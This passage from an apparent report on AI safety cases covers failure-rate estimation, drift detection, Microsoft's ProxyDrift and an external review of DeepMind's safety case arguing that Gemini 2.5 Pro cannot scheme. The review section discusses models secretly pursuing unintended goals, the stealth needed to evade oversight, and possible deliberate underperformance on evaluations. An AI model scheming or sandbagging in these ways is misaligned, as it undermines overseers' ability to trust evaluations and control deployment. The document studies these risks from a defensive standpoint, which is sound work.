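Cells without data are a more serious weakness. In these cells, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong counts as one where it is always right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such cells exist. It may explain why the estimated failure rates in their three practice problems with points were lower than the error rates on ordinary test data: 0.49% against 1.8%, 0.83% against 8.0%, and 0.52% against 0.79%.

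The published upper bounds also look too tight. By the paper's formula, the bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, but the printed bounds match 1.96 times the variance itself. For the first problem, the printed bound is 0.490% and the formula gives 0.88%. (If the column headed as variances really contains standard deviations, the bounds are correct.)

Later work applies the weighted sum to language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses each agent's test results, a log of use, and the rule for combining the agents' answers to estimate how often a team of AI agents will fail. In its method, assessors choose kinds of task that are each roughly uniform in difficulty, and the share of each kind can vary when the log is short. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also predicts the chance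 that a future period will pass without any failure, which is often closer to what a safety case needs. For instance, a detector with a miss rate of 3.8% has only a 46% chance of finding 20 pedestrians in a row.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Frontier language models rarely come with a list of conditions or a measured failure rate, so the link between tests and use depends on argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm through scheming. According to the case, the model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and evaluations showed that it lacked the necessary abilities.

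Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the evaluations, but found gaps in several steps of the argument.

The safety case covers "internal deployment" but does not describe in any detail which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee it. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. Without that description, nobody can judge whether the evaluation tasks resemble the model's actual work.

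The reviewers also judged that the evaluations gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The drop from moderate to weak is in effect a low representativeness rating. The safety case did not rule out that the model had deliberately performed badly.

Barrett and colleagues then looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed. They do show that one bad change can pass ordinary controls, which weakens the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe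 harm. (The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves chose as the threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example.)

The case also doesn't describe what observation would make it invalid. This matters because the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and Google is working to improve some of them because they also make a model more useful. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly addresses this problem. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough to assume that, if a model stays below them, no model developed before the next regular test will reach a dangerous level. This in effect limits the claim to the period before that test, but the limit relies on a guess about the speed of progress.

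According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind accepts that the objections its own researchers listed are important but maintains that the case will hold in the near future. The original authors reason that supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable supervision would need comparable skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues consider this an intuitive analogy without much evidence. They had little contact with the company and could not establish whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the case was a research exercise, the missing description of users and oversight is a smaller fault, but the weak link between the tests and deployment remains a problem.

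### Cases written only for release

The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field more than to one company. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI take their name from industries such as aviation but leave out much of the practice. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system retires. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. AI developers, in contrast, tend to finish a model, test it, and then write an argument for releasing it.

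Feakins and colleagues also found a published argument in which test evidence is offered as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The argument omits the reasoning that should connect the two, where a developer would have to explain why the tests resemble what attackers would try.

Their alternative is a sample argument about two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, it covers controls during development, at deployment and after release. They assembled it from published research, so they have yet to show that it would work for a real model.

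The criticised work gives the later stages some attention. Some of it proposes continuous monitoring, and one influential framework mentions that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. The criticism is most convincing for data, because a team that chooses the deployment conditions and the acceptable gap after training and testing its model already knows which choices would let the model pass.

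Reviews at several stages, such as before staff start using a model and again before its release, would come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want than a single argument at the end. A safety case also needs rules for what happens after release.

### Detecting that a case has lapsed

A safety case lapses when one of its supporting claims is no longer true or can no longer be shown to be true. The system may still be safe, but the old evidence is not enough to establish that.

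Monitors that check inputs at run time react fastest. A car can compare the light level, its position and the state of its camera with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD), and slow down or hand over control when it leaves those limits. Kläs and colleagues distinguish these simple checks from programs that try to recognise any unfamiliar input. Measuring how many unfamiliar inputs such a program catches would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these programs as a last line of defence, but doubt that the programs' effect should be included in the calculation. The effect of a GPS check can be included, because a developer can estimate how often cars cross the border and how often GPS fails.

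A change in how often a condition occurs can be detected only over many encounters, each of which may be ordinary. The manufacturer can compare the share of encounters at night each month with the 43% limit. If the true share is 40% and the cars log 500 encounters a month, the measured share will exceed the limit by chance about one month in twelve. With 2,000 encounters a month, that happens about once in 300 months.

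The log will also understate the share of pedestrians encountered at night if the cars record only those the detector finds, because the detector misses pedestrians more often at night than by day. A true night share of 40% then appears as 38%. Using hours driven after dark, or a random sample of video that people have checked, would avoid this.

Someone has to label a sample to find out whether the detector has become worse at night or whether the correct answers have changed. In a random sample of 200 night encounters, a rise in the miss rate from 8% to 16% would increase the expected number of misses from 16 to 32, which would be hard to overlook.

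Some changes call for a review before anyone sees new data:

- A new or altered model. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, and Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on that hardware. For a chatbot, a developer can also replay recent conversations through the new model.
- A new sensor or setting, such as the lens that the detector's manufacturer changed in October.
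- New users, places or purposes, such as the taxi company with its late shifts.

Under AMLAS, developers should record such assumptions in a log when they deploy a system. Paterson and colleagues also want developers to check periodically whether the safety requirements themselves are still suitable. They cite a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in the clinic revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen. The team had to revise its hazard analysis, and comparing input shares would never have shown that this was necessary.

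### Drift in requests that nobody may read

Privacy rules prevent Microsoft's engineers from reading users' requests, so the company has to track changes in use without doing so. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, Microsoft's system for an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside a protected environment, a language model labels each request on 17 dimensions, such as intent, subject and urgency, and software records four more, such as language and length. Only the labels leave that environment, and every day the system calculates the share of requests with each label. These shares serve as the reference distribution.

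For each dimension, ProxyDrift measures the distance between the shares in real use and those in a test set. It uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to a maximum of 1. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and computes

alignment = 1 − measured distance / average distance after shuffling.

A negative result counts as 0. For the pedestrian detector's test set, the distance is 0.30 and the average after shuffling is 0.38, so the alignment is 0.21. Levit and colleagues call an alignment below one third "bad" and one of two thirds or above "good". The same mismatch fell in the top band of Tipton's index.

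The overall score is a weighted average over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the system reduces the weight of a dimension that largely repeats another. The team compared three datasets with a week of real requests for Excel files in April 2026.

| Dataset | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Existing test set, written by hand | 0.284 |
| Synthetic set, each dimension sampled separately | 0.897 |
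| Synthetic set that also preserves links between dimensions | 0.917 |

The two high scores are unsurprising, because the team drew the synthetic sets from the same shares it then compared them with. The small difference between them shows a limit of the score, which compares one dimension at a time and so would barely register a shortage of a combination such as rainy nights. The low score of the existing test set is the useful finding. It shows that the set, which the product's engineers had built over several years to exercise the product's functions, did not resemble what people asked for.

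The mismatch seems to have inflated the product's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model that graded the results gave an average of 4.29 for accuracy on the old test set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores, but another possible reason for the gap is that requests written by a language model are harder to fulfil than real ones with the same labels. The synthetic requests look natural enough that a second language model could tell them from human ones only 54% of the time, or 65% with hints about what to look for, but this does not show that the two kinds are equally difficult.

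The labels also contain errors. To measure them, the team generated requests from known labels, labelled the requests again and compared the original labels with the new ones. After the team merged or redefined confusing categories, the average distance between the two fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who changes the labels in this way has to recompute the reference distribution, or the relabelling will look like a change in use.

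All these scores measure the quality of documents, not safety, and an alignment score alone does not show whether a change in use is harmful. Levit and colleagues studied 5,293 requests that users had rated and found that seven dimensions, including intent, subject and length, consistently helped to predict whether the user was satisfied. An operator with a safety case could similarly measure the rate of harmful replies for each label, find the labels where it is high, and limit their share of use, as the manufacturer did for night driving.
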